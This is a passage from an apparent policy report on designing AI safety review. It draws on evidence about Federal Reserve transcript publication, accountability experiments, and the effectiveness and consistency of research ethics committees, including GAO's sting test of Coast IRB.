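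Hansen and colleagues compared the two effects by tracking whether other members later took up topics a member had raised. By this measure, newer members gained influence, including over Greenspan, so the researchers judged that discipline was at least as strong as conformity. They do not claim that monetary policy improved. Their measure may understate the harm from conformity because it misses objections that members kept to themselves.

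Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate the quality of the recommendations themselves. They analysed 5,570 recommendations from 1970 to 2008 and calculated how members would have behaved if the meetings had always been private or always public. Disagreement fell on average after 1993, but publicity increased the overall chance of a correct recommendation. This was mainly because members wanted to look competent and unbiased, so both those who tended to favour high rates and those who tended to favour low ones became more moderate.

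This is the best evidence that less dissent can go along with better decisions. Executives who want to release a model might also restrain themselves if outsiders were going to read their arguments. However, publicity improved recommendations in recessions and made them worse in booms. Someone who cared much more about one kind of mistake could therefore prefer private meetings, and in AI safety a missed danger may be far worse than a needless delay. Iaryczower and colleagues also inferred which policy was correct from economic forecasts and the pattern of the members' recommendations, without checking the recommendations against what later happened to the economy.

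Publicity may also encourage people to speak to their own supporters. The same study found that regional presidents responded more to unemployment in their own districts once their remarks were going to be public. In the researchers' simulations, larger differences between regions led to more mistakes when meetings were public but had no effect when meetings were private.

Transcripts don't record what members agreed before the meeting. Calomiris (2020) argues that the Fed now negotiates embarrassing disagreements in private, and notes that governors cast only 4 of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013. Publishing transcripts can't fully explain why governors dissented so rarely, since votes were also public before 1993. But Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. When Hansen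 and colleagues left the governors out of their analysis, their main results became stronger, so private talks with governors do not explain the changes they found. The governors may still have moved some of their real discussion outside the meeting.

Privacy did not give dissenters much power either. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025) studied transcripts of Fed meetings from 1966 to 1990, when members believed their discussions were private. UT Austin's summary of the research, *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), reports that the chair's preferred policy change passed almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences had little effect. A closed meeting may produce more objections than an open one, but the person in charge can still ignore them.

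### Answering for the process or the result

Psychologists have studied the effects of an audience more directly by telling some participants that they will have to justify their judgments. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect on it, or increase it. People are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason for asking, and cares more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about a particular answer.

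The timing of scrutiny matters because people defend what they have already decided. In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock gave participants evidence about a murder case. Participants who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those told before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this mistake, but being told afterward did not help.

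Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger later asked people for their opinions on controversial political issues. When participants knew their audience's politics, they shifted their stated views towards the audience's. When they did not know, they considered more sides of the issue. Participants who had already committed to a position mostly looked for ways to defend it.

Even careful thought can go wrong. In another experiment, Tetlock and Boettger asked participants to predict students' grades from a mixture of useful and irrelevant facts. Accountable participants let the irrelevant facts influence them more, perhaps because they felt they should use everything they had. Reviewers who receive a very long safety report from a company may have the same problem.

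Safety reviewers inside a company often lack the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock recommend. They usually know that their executives hope to release the model, and the easy way to please those executives is to agree. The views of a system card's readers are less predictable, but staff who write the card after the decision have a strong reason to defend what the company has done.

Lerner and Tetlock based their preference for process accountability over outcome accountability on experiments that compared the two. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that people were less likely to keep investing in their own failing choice if they expected others to judge how they made the decision. In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that process accountability improved some aspects of probability judgments, while outcome accountability tended to harm them. Outcomes depend partly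 on luck, so answering for them can cause stress without showing people how to do better.

Later experiments have made the case for process less clear. Bart de Langhe and colleagues (2011) found that holding people accountable for their process had an advantage when they could reach the right answer by adding up separate clues, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Judging an AI model may often be the second kind of task. Skill at hacking and a habit of exceeding instructions might each be tolerable alone but very dangerous together. Reviewers who have to justify every step may still prefer to score each risk separately, because that is easier to explain.

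Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) ran a much longer experiment, in which more than a thousand people forecast world events for ten months. The researchers held each person accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither, chosen at random. All the accountable groups did better than the group that wasn't accountable for either. People accountable only for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable only for reasoning, and their lead grew over time. But the reasoning group shared their knowledge more effectively, which helped other people make better forecasts. The group accountable for both made better forecasts than the reasoning group and shared knowledge more effectively than the accuracy group.

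Feedback probably explains much of the difference from the earlier studies. The forecasters kept finding out whether they had been right, whereas participants in a short laboratory session have little chance to learn from their mistakes. Decisions to release a major model are also too rare to provide much feedback. But reviewers make many smaller predictions along the way, such as how long a safeguard will withstand outside testers. A company could score some of these predictions within weeks.

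### Designing a record that encourages discipline

Nearly all of this evidence comes from central bankers, students and amateur forecasters, so it can suggest how to design a safety review but can't show that the design will work. Delaying publication has the most direct support in Prat's model, because it gives outsiders time to learn the result before they judge the reviewer. But delay isn't a complete remedy, since the Fed's members conformed more even with a five-year delay.

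The Bank of England has tried to keep the discussion that benefits from privacy separate from the part that benefits from publicity. Hansen and colleagues describe how its monetary policy committee debates freely on the first day of a meeting and reads prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, but not the first, after an eight-year delay. Members can think aloud without an audience but still have to defend their conclusions.

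Eight years is far too long to wait in AI, where a company may be preparing a model's successor within weeks of its release. The people exposed to a model also need to know about its dangers immediately. A company could publish the test results and arguments at once, then wait perhaps six months before revealing which reviewer said what. Reviewers' conformity depends on outsiders linking a verdict to a person, so the delay would protect reviewers without hiding the evidence.

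The company should immediately publish objections and the answers to them. A record of the final vote is not enough, since the Fed's votes have differed from its discussions. Withholding reviewers' names at first would make it safer to object, and knowing they would be named later would still give them a reason to prepare. None of this works if the company can redact the objections it finds most embarrassing.

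Independent first votes deal with a different source of conformity. Greenspan opened the policy discussion with his own proposal, so everyone else had to decide whether to contradict the chairman. Reviewers who write down their judgments before hearing from colleagues or executives can't follow their lead. The US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, which assess new drugs, voted in turn until the late 2000s, when the agency moved them to simultaneous voting. After voting, members state their votes and reasons for the record. A safety panel could also keep the first votes alongside the final ones to show readers how many people changed their minds during the meeting.

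Voting independently would not solve the problem in the worked example, where reviewers say "safe" whatever their colleagues think, because most models are safe. Asking reviewers for the probability that the model is dangerous, instead of a verdict, might help. A reviewer who sees signs of danger should answer 25%, and one who doesn't should answer about 4%. If reviewers' reputations depend on a score that rewards accurate probabilities over many predictions, they do best by answering honestly. Executives would then have to decide openly how much risk is too much, and they could stop a release at 25% even though the model was probably safe.

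## What is known about whether research ethics committees protect participants

Unlike central bankers and forecasters, research ethics committees approve work that could directly injure people. A committee must approve most research on human beings before it starts, judging from documents whether the dangers are acceptable. Wealthy countries have required this for decades. If careful, documented review reliably prevents harm, these committees should be among the best places to find evidence of it.

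In the United States, research ethics committees are called institutional review boards. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, describes the scandal that led Congress to act. In 1932, the Public Health Service began a study of how syphilis progresses in Tuskegee, Alabama, and enrolled hundreds of Black men. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but nobody offered it to the men who had the disease until a news story exposed the study in 1972. Two years later, Congress required institutions that applied for federal health research money to set up committees.

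*Defining and Advancing IRB Quality & Effectiveness* (Lynch, 2024) traces expert review to a 1953 policy at the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health. The policy was based on the idea that researchers had too much at stake to judge their own hazardous studies alone. In 1969 the government convened a panel of experts to review the Tuskegee study, and the panel advised continuing it.

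An American research ethics committee must now have at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. It must keep minutes that record its votes and its reasons for requiring changes, and it must give researchers written reasons when it rejects a study. A safety panel at an AI company has a similar job. Both judge proposals in advance, relying on documents that mostly come from people who want to go ahead. The harm they most need to prevent is rare, so either could perform badly for years before anyone noticed.

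### Where the comparison fails

University officials can't approve a study that their ethics committee has rejected, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. Research participants agree to take part and can leave, whereas the owner of a computer that an AI model attacks never had a choice. A trial also enrols a limited number of people, while a released model can affect millions within days.

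The reviewers' incentives differ too. Lynch notes that committees are more likely to get into trouble for approving bad research than for blocking good research, which makes them cautious. Reviewers inside an AI company probably face more pressure to approve, because delaying a release immediately costs their employer money. Even if ethics committees protect people well, a company panel with less power and the opposite incentives might not.

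Ethics committees are not always financially independent, since many now belong to separate organisations that earn revenue from each review. GAO found that such committees reviewed 48% of American research on investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012, and that private equity investment had helped to consolidate them into fewer organisations. Some policymakers worry that these committees put the number of reviews ahead of protecting participants. An AI developer that pays outside testers creates a similar conflict of interest.

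### Many studies, but few about participants

Lynch describes research ethics committees as a burdensome policy whose efficacy nobody has ever tested. In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 studies of American committees. The committees varied in how they applied the regulations, how long they took and what they decided, but the studies did not show how well the committees protected participants.

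Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, searched more widely and found 198 studies published between 1979 and 2014. Of these, 147 examined administrative processes and 103 reported the views of committee members, but only seven studied research participants. None of the 198 was a controlled trial of a review procedure. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of committees' decisions without giving a measurable definition of either.

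Only two of the studies followed research over time. In one, Denham and colleagues traced projects that a British committee had approved between 1970 and 1978. Researchers had completed 43% of them and abandoned 20%, but these figures don't measure participants' safety. In the other, McKenzie and colleagues struggled to get ethical approval for a long-term follow-up of approved trials because they had not asked the trials' researchers for consent to read their ethics applications.

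Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, explain why audits and accreditation can't fill this gap. Auditors look mainly at structure and process, such as who sits on a committee, whether its procedures are complete and whether it documents its reviews. A committee can document that it considered a study's risks without having weighed them well. It can confirm that a consent form contains all the relevant information even though participants won't understand it. Coleman and Bouësseau want researchers to find out whether review:

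- improves participants' understanding of risks and benefits
- affects their decisions about whether to take part
- changes their experience of the study or their attitudes to research
- makes research less risky
- makes research more responsive to what local communities need
- produces guidance that researchers follow.

Research ethics committees mostly review plans, not what happens on the ward. *Fitting a square peg in a round hole?* (2025) reports the views of an expert panel on collaborative health research with vulnerable groups. Nobody on the panel agreed that the current system effectively monitors such research after approval, and 68% disagreed. These are opinions, not a count of harms, but they concern the stage at which participants face the risks.

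*Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* (Lynch, Abdirisak and colleagues, 2020) examined ten tools for judging research ethics committees and found that eight had no way of assessing what happened to participants. The other two covered such things as adverse events, failures of informed consent and participants' experiences.

Lynch, Eriksen and Clapp interviewed 20 committee directors and 43 other people with a stake in the system, including researchers, patient advocates and sponsors. According to Relias Media, which publishes news for health professionals, the directors tended to define quality as whatever their institutions already measured, and most were satisfied with those measures. When asked for the core elements of quality, directors talked about qualified staff, compliance and helping research along, but not participant protection or thoughtful review. They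 surely care about both, but an institution that tracks only speed and compliance will mainly learn how to improve those.

### What inspectors find

Two federal agencies inspect the roughly 2,300 American committees. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers research on the products it regulates, and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) covers research that the health department conducts or supports. Many committees answer to both. GAO analysed twelve years of their inspections.

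| Fiscal years 2010 to 2021 | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Completed inspections | 1,599 | 88 |
| Routine inspections among these | 1,469 | 29 |
| Studies examined at each inspection | Up to 3 | 30 to 50 |
| Inspections that found violations | 4% (most serious category only) | 42% (any violation by the committee) |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the FDA put less serious problems in a separate category. OHRP also inspects more thoroughly, sending eight to ten people who sit in on committee meetings as well as read files, but it inspects less than 1% of its committees in a year. OHRP officials told GAO that recent routine inspections had not uncovered major systemic problems. GAO replied that this might be because OHRP did so few inspections.

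In its warning letters and orders, the FDA most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, faults that a committee could fix without making any study safer.

Inspectors also choose which committees to inspect using unreliable data. Both agencies consider how many studies a committee reports reviewing, and OHRP does not check the figures. One organisation with eight committees reported their combined total for each committee, so each figure was eight times the true average. AI developers already publish many numbers about their own safety work that outsiders cannot check.

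GAO concluded that neither agency had assessed whether committees protect people. It gave several reasons: there are no validated measures, money for research is scarce, and a committee's contribution is hard to isolate because it is only one of several safeguards. Officials had considered a central database of adverse events when they revised the federal rules, but dropped the idea after many commenters doubted it would be a valid measure.

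### What the health department did next

GAO recommended that the health department bring people together to examine ways of measuring effectiveness, and adopt them "as appropriate". The department first consulted SACHRP, its advisory committee on research protections. SACHRP (2023) recommended relying on inspections, accreditation, peer review and training in the short term, but acknowledged that these are proxies for effectiveness. It also called for better definitions, new tools and research grants.

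In October 2024, OHRP and the FDA held a public meeting on four possible approaches: checking compliance after approval, accreditation and peer review, participants' experiences, and the quality of committees' deliberations. Their summary, *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), shows how hard it is to use any of these to show that participants are protected. A representative of the main accrediting body presented a survey in which 73% of respondents from accredited organisations thought accreditation strengthened the protection of participants. But these respondents had spent money and months of work getting accredited, and 150 of the 253 administrators invited did not reply.

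At the same meeting, Luke Gelinas, who chairs committees at a large independent review company, warned against judging committees by how many participants are harmed, since that also depends on luck and on what the researchers do. Gelinas would instead ask whether the committee was justified in approving the study, given the information it had.

Investigating individual harms can still expose bad reviews, even though that objection to simple counts is sound. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died after inhaling the chemical hexamethonium in an asthma study that a committee at Johns Hopkins University had approved. Investigators found that the researchers and the committee had both missed publications from decades earlier that linked the chemical to lung damage. A single death is not enough to estimate how often the committee made such mistakes.

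GAO has since closed its recommendation on effectiveness as implemented because the meetings were held, although it notes that the department did not adopt any new approach. The other three recommendations, on inspections and data, were still open in December 2025, when OHRP said that staff cuts were slowing its work. The FDA had made more progress. It found that independent committees reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the committees it selected for inspection, and it now plans to inspect each independent committee at least every five years.

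### Judging committees by whether they are reasonable

Some researchers doubt that studies should aim to measure protection directly. Lynch co-chairs the Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO), a group of researchers, ethicists and committee staff founded in 2018 to study how well ethics oversight works. She argues that committees apply standards, such as "reasonable" risk and "equitable" selection, rather than precise rules like a speed limit. Several different decisions can meet a standard, so asking whether a committee made the right one often makes little sense. Courts face a similar problem in medical malpractice cases, where they ask whether the doctor took reasonable care.

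On this view, reasonableness is itself the outcome to measure. Lynch proposes that a reasonable committee listens to the people its decisions affect, has the necessary expertise, deliberates carefully and learns from its own precedents. If a participant is harmed, either the cause was outside the committee's control, the committee was unreasonable, or people disagree about what is reasonable and need to discuss it further.

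Nobody disputed the deaths in a trial of oxygen treatment for premature babies, but they couldn't settle whether the ethics committee had made a mistake. Between 2004 and 2009, doctors at 22 American sites randomly assigned babies to a higher or lower range of oxygen levels, both within professional guidelines. The lower range caused less eye disease, but more babies in that group died. In 2013 the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) decided that the consent forms approved at the lead site had failed to describe the foreseeable risks. Many researchers disagreed, arguing that the babies faced no more danger than in ordinary care. OHRP suspended enforcement while it wrote guidance on which risks count as foreseeable, and it had not finished by January 2023.

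However, the features Lynch lists are mostly about process. Someone would still have to show that committees with these features approve safer studies, which is the link Donabedian wanted before using process to measure quality. If reasonableness counts as the outcome by definition, nobody has to establish that link. This may be acceptable for value judgements, such as how much risk is worth taking for new knowledge, but much less so for factual ones, such as whether hexamethonium damages the lungs.

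### What the missing evidence means

Defenders of the committees can argue that much of the benefit would go unrecorded. Researchers who know that a committee will read their plan may never propose a dangerous study, and nobody keeps a record of unproposed studies. Coleman and Bouësseau criticize how little anyone has measured, but they still expect almost any review system to help in a country that has none. Researchers who must submit a protocol have to write one, and those who must document consent are less likely to enrol people without asking them. Coleman and Bouësseau think this should weed out the worst abuses.

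Committees also change the studies they approve, so a high approval rate doesn't mean they do nothing. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports that Lidz and colleagues recorded 104 reviews by 20 committees at large medical institutions. The committees asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews and often asked for changes to the research design.

The same data also support criticism of the committees. When a study carried more than minimal risk, 21% of the reviews did not address ways to reduce it, and half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. Staff and individual reviewers may have dealt with a problem before the meeting, so silence in the meeting does not prove neglect. But the committees gave by far the most consistent attention to the wording of consent forms, and there is little evidence that their edits help participants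 understand them. Coleman and Bouësseau cite critics who think the edits may make the forms longer and more confusing.

In a 2019 paper, Lynch and other members of AEREO compared the committees to parachutes, alluding to an old joke in medicine that nobody has run a randomised trial to show that parachutes work. Nicholls and colleagues' review suggests that hardly anyone has looked for evidence that the committees work, so the lack of it should count little against them. But people trust parachutes without a trial because the effect of jumping without one is large and obvious. Most research is not very dangerous even without review, so it is not obvious how much difference a committee makes.

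Defenders sometimes add that America has had nothing like Tuskegee since the committees arrived. This is weak evidence that the committees protect participants, because over the same period patients gained more legal rights, doctors became less willing to deceive them, and lawyers and journalists paid more attention to medical research.

### The case against the committees

The law professor Carl Schneider doubts the whole system, partly because its benefit is unproven. In *The Censor's Hand* (2015), he argues that research is seldom very dangerous, that committees work without clear rules or real accountability, and that they do more harm than good by obstructing useful studies. The historian Zachary Schrag argues more narrowly in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that officials extended rules designed for medical experiments to interviews and surveys without showing that social scientists had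 been hurting people on a scale that justified this.

Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer, is less hostile to review in principle. In *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023), he places much of the blame on regulators who made institutions afraid. SACHRP recounts that after congressional hearings in 1997, federal agencies increased their scrutiny and suspended several committees. Whitney thinks institutions responded by protecting themselves, with more paperwork and slower reviews. Lynch, who wants to improve the committees rather than abolish them, also sees an "audit culture" in which ticking boxes replaces ethical judgement.

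In 2011 Whitney and Schneider proposed a way to estimate how many people die because ethics review delays research. In simplified form, if a new treatment will prevent 1,200 deaths a year and review delays its arrival by three months, the delay leads to 300 deaths, which could easily exceed the number of participants that review saves. The estimate assumes that the trial succeeds and that each month of delay in the research delays the treatment for patients by a month. Few trials lead to treatments that save so many people. But the logic is sound, and these victims are as hard to identify as the people whom review protects, since patients who die waiting for a treatment rarely know that it was on its way.

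The evidence that ethics review imposes burdens is better than the evidence that it has benefits, though weaker than critics often suggest. AEREO, on its University of Pennsylvania website, describes the burdens as well studied. But Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, found good reason to think review burdensome only for research at several sites, where several local committees review the same study. The US government has since partly addressed this by requiring that a single committee review most federally funded research involving more than one institution. Silberman and Kahn also noted that nobody was collecting systematic national data on how review affects research.

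Neither side has shown it is right about the overall balance. It is plausible both that prior review prevents the worst abuses and that many of its finer demands achieve little. Advocates of similar panels for AI developers can reasonably cite the first point, but these committees don't prove that a documented review makes people safe enough that testing is unnecessary.

### What it would take to find out

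An experiment that let some studies start without review and compared the harm with that in reviewed studies would raise legal and ethical problems, and it would have to be very large. Suppose that serious, preventable harm would occur in one study in 1,000 without review, and that review halves this rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. In October 2022, just over 21,000 registered studies were recruiting participants in the United States.

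More common outcomes make the task manageable. If independent experts found an avoidable risk in 20% of the plans reviewed under one procedure and 10% of those reviewed under another, about 200 plans in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The experts would have to judge the plans without knowing which procedure each had gone through. They could also compare the version researchers first submitted with the version the committee approved, to see whether the changes reduced risk or only lengthened the consent form.

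Such a study would still not measure deterrence. For that, researchers would need to know what their colleagues propose when they don't expect a review. Countries introducing committees for the first time could do so region by region, in random order. The United States missed a simpler opportunity when it revised its rules to exempt more kinds of low-risk research from review. *Researcher: Measure the Quality and Efficacy of IRBs*, an article from Relias Media, urged committees to collect performance data before and after the change in January 2019. With data on participants as well, researchers could have checked whether the newly exempt studies became riskier.

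A convincing study would also have to follow participants after approval, ask them what they understood and experienced, and check whether researchers did what the committee told them. It would need to choose its measures in advance, and the committees under study should not score the results. AI developers release far too few major models to learn much from counting disasters, so they depend even more on intermediate measures, such as whether a review led to changes that made a safeguard harder to break.

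### Opening the committees to the public

Most ethics committees meet in private, partly because research plans contain trade secrets and unpublished ideas. Lynch lists this lack of transparency as one reason the committees are hard to study. Lynch, Anderson and Johnson (2023) argue in *Inclusive, engaged, and accountable institutional review boards* that committees should give defensible justifications for their decisions, draw on the views of the communities involved and be accountable to the public.

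Some information about ethics review is already public. American regulators publish their inspection findings, and researchers running federally funded clinical trials must post one approved consent form on a public website. OHRP officials told GAO that these forms could help people examine the quality of review. Researchers may wait until recruitment has ended to post the form, so it often comes too late for people deciding whether to take part. The form also shows the wording a committee accepted, but not what its members worried about or which risks they failed to discuss. New Zealand's national health ethics committees are more open, publishing minutes and letting the public attend part of their meetings.

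Committees could also share their reasoning with each other. The sociologist Laura Stark observed three American committees and found that they rely heavily on local precedents, their own past decisions in similar cases. A decision that follows these precedents may seem arbitrary to outsiders who can't see them. In 2021 several researchers, including Lynch and Coleman, tested ways of summarising decisions for future use. Publishing such summaries would let other committees reuse good reasoning, but could also spread mistakes.

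No one knows whether any of this protects participants. Nicholls and colleagues found no controlled trial of any change to ethics review, including opening meetings to the public. The best evidence comes from individual cases, such as a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. In 1995 a federal advisory committee debated the plan in public, and a reviewer objected that it was too risky for volunteers who were not seriously ill. As Sheryl Gay Stolberg reported in the *New York Times* in 1999, the committee approved the trial after the researchers agreed to put the experimental virus into the bloodstream instead of sending it directly to the liver. The FDA later reversed this change, and nobody told the committee. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in the trial in September 1999.

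Nobody knows whether the committee's version would have saved him. The open meeting did lead to a serious objection and a change to the plan, and there is no evidence that many private reviews achieve as much. But the meeting could not protect anyone from a later decision made in private. An AI developer that publishes its case for a release would also need to publish later changes to the model and its safeguards. Otherwise, outsiders would be checking a plan that the company no longer follows.

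## What happened when the same or deliberately flawed studies were sent to ethics committees

Researchers can test an ethics committee's judgement without waiting for anyone to be injured. They can send the same study to several committees and compare the answers, or send a study with known flaws and see whether the committee finds them. Both methods examine the committee's decision, which audits and opinion surveys mostly don't, but neither measures harm to participants.

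### One study, many committees

In the early 2000s the physician Lee Green and colleagues needed approval from each of the 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics where they wanted to run an observational study. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, in which experienced committee members can approve low-risk research without a full meeting. *Impact of IRB Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006) reports that ten sites gave the study expedited review and 31 required a full one. One site exempted it from review, although it did not qualify for exemption, and one rejected it as too risky.

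About three quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, some of them three or more times. Most wanted new wording in the consent form, and only 12% asked for substantive changes. Twenty-three sites required sections in the consent form that did not apply to the study. Twelve asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two of them refused to withdraw the request. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286.

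Green and colleagues were writing about committees that had delayed their own work. Much of the British evidence also comes from researchers whose work was delayed, according to *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee Decision-Making* (Angell, Sutton and colleagues, 2006). Angell's team set up a fairer comparison. They chose 18 real applications of different types and had all three committees in one English health region review each of them. Only one committee's decision counted. The other two received the application among their ordinary business, with nothing to mark it as part of the study, though members may sometimes have guessed.

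All three committees agreed on 11 of the 18 applications. They gave ten of these a provisional opinion, meaning they wanted changes or more information, and refused the other. Angell and colleagues calculated kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They got 0.29 (95% confidence interval -0.06 to 0.73), so the true level could be anywhere from no better than chance to fairly good.

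Two of the seven disagreements were minor. In one, a committee approved outright an application that the others wanted amended, and in the other, a committee thought the project did not need its review. In each of the other five, at least one committee refused an application that another was willing to consider with changes. One committee refused five applications and the others refused two each, so a researcher's chances depended partly on where the application went.

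England's Health Research Authority, which coordinates 67 committees, now runs such comparisons by sending committees real applications that have already been decided. In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analysed the minutes from two of these exercises. They also included a trial in premature babies that Gale and colleagues had presented to 12 committees without telling them it was a test.

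| Study under review | Committees | Final or only opinion | Average share of a committee's topics that were widely shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 23% |
| "Safer sleep boxes" for newborn babies | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 35% |
| Blood transfusion practices in premature babies | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 32% |

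The last column shows how much the committees' concerns overlapped. Trace and Kolstoe sorted everything in the minutes into topics and identified those that about half or more of the committees had discussed. Most of the topics a typical committee raised were not among these. In the herbal medicine exercise, the committees raised 130 topics between them, and only eight came up at more than half the meetings. Some of this variety is harmless, since many of the rarer topics concerned the wording of forms. The committees in the first two exercises also couldn't question the researchers, who might have resolved some of their concerns.

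These committees kept fuller records than most, using a standard template with ten headings. Trace and Kolstoe still could not tell from the minutes why some committees refused the herbal medicine study while others gave it a provisional opinion. Some minutes recorded no issues under a heading, then listed issues of that kind among the reasons for the decision. Anyone trying to judge an AI company's safety panel from its minutes could have the same difficulty.

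### What disagreement can prove

If each application has one right decision, disagreement limits how often committees can be right. Nine committees gave the herbal medicine study a provisional opinion and six refused it, so at most 60% of them were correct. The limit for the sleep boxes is 75%. In Angell's comparison, at most 46 of the 54 decisions (85%) were correct. These limits assume that the most common decision was always right, so the true figures could be much lower.

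This argument's weak point is that it assumes there is a single right decision. All three committees that refused the trial in premature babies objected to its opt-out consent, under which babies would take part unless their parents declined. The other nine eventually accepted it. People can reasonably disagree about opt-out consent, and Angell and colleagues allow that some differences in moral judgement may be unavoidable or even desirable. But reasonable disagreement does not excuse the site that exempted Green's study when the rules did not permit it, or the five sites that demanded permission to use physicians' health information, which the researchers were not asking for.

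Agreement between committees proves even less, because they all read the same application by the same researchers and may all miss a danger it leaves out. Committees would also agree perfectly if they approved every study, although their reviews would then protect nobody.

The American rule that one committee should review most federally funded research at several sites would have spared Green and colleagues much of their delay. But under this rule the decision still depends on which committee reviews the study, and there is no second review to reveal that inconsistency or catch a danger the first one missed.

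### Studies with known defects

A seeded flaw is a defect that someone plants in a case under review to see whether the reviewers catch it. Because the tester knows about the defect in advance, they can judge the reviewers' answer without relying on what other committees think.

In 1982, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz published an early test of this kind, *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards*. They sent three research plans to committees at 32 major American universities with medical colleges, and 22 took part. Each plan had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form.

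According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, a substantial number of committees approved the flawed designs. But Goldman and Katz reported in their abstract that the committees largely agreed in withholding approval, though they gave inconsistent reasons. Both could be true if many committees accepted the design but withheld approval because of the consent form. In either case, the committees objected to the consent forms fairly consistently but did not consistently identify what was wrong with them.

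A committee that rejects a dangerous plan for the wrong reason has missed the danger. The researchers will fix what it objected to and resubmit the plan, and the committee may then approve it. Counting rejections would therefore make the committees look better than they were. The test also included no sound plans for comparison, so a committee that rejected everything would have appeared to perform perfectly.

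The chair of one participating committee objected that judging scientific design was not part of the committee's job. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge gained. A badly designed trial may expose its participants to risks without producing any knowledge to justify them.

### The government's invented gel

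Goldman and Katz's committees knew they were taking part in a study. Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO tested three committees without their knowledge. Kutz (2009) described the operation to a congressional subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*.

GAO's investigators invented a medical device company, with a mailbox as its only premises, and a gel for use inside women's bodies after surgery. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* gives the gel's name as Adhesiabloc and reports that the investigators based it on a real product that had been withdrawn from the market. The investigators used information from the internet to write a vague plan for testing the gel on people, and forged a medical licence and career history for the doctor in charge. The gel resembled several of the FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices, which normally need the agency's permission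 before a trial can begin.

The investigators then picked three independent committees with relatively light paperwork and communicated with them only by email and fax, since a phone call or visit would have exposed the investigators.

Coast IRB, a company in Colorado, unanimously approved the study. The investigators had told it that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale. Coast did not check the FDA's public database, which had no record of any clearance. According to its minutes, the board took the supposed clearance as evidence that the gel needed no further risk assessment. The plan mentioned safety tests on animals, but the board never asked for the results. Before the vote, it did have the investigators rewrite the consent form so that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand it. When it approved the study, the board recorded its view that the gel was "probably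 very safe".

The other two committees asked questions the investigators could not answer. One asked for the results of the animal tests, and the other for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. The investigators withdrew their proposal and later called to ask what the reviewers had thought. The manager of one committee had worried that the gel could cause life-threatening infections. A member of the other, with 15 years' experience, called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the vote to reject it was unanimous.

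Medical Device Daily (2009) reported that Daniel Dueber, Coast's chief executive, told Congress the company was the victim of an "elaborate scheme". Coast also pointed out that it had uncovered the fraud itself in early March 2009, according to CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation* (2009). Committees do have to trust applicants to some extent, and none of the three questioned the forged licence or career history. But two of them refused the study because the plan contained no good evidence of safety, which Coast could also have noticed without detecting the forgery.

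On 14 April 2009 the FDA sent Coast a warning letter. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009), the company agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to allow no new participants in existing ones. Coast at first planned to correct its faults, but clients including the biotechnology company Genentech reportedly left. The Gray Sheet's *Coast IRB closes doors* (2009) reports that Coast transferred its work to a committee in Maryland. Coast had about 300 active trials at the time.

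The test shows that a working committee, overseeing real trials, could approve a dangerous study based on a false claim. It gives almost no information about how often this happens. Two refusals in three attempts suggest a detection rate of 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%. That range also assumes that the investigators chose committees at random. They instead looked for committees with light paperwork, which may have led them to less careful ones.

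### The death of Ellen Roche

An asthma study killed Ellen Roche at Johns Hopkins University in 2001. Its ethics committee had also relied on a safety claim that it had not properly checked, though in this case nobody had forged anything. The researchers, led by Alkis Togias, wanted to know how healthy lungs keep their airways open. They planned to have healthy volunteers inhale hexamethonium, which blocks certain nerve signals, followed by a drug that narrows the airways. Doctors had once prescribed hexamethonium for high blood pressure, but the FDA withdrew its approval in 1972 and had never approved an inhaled form.

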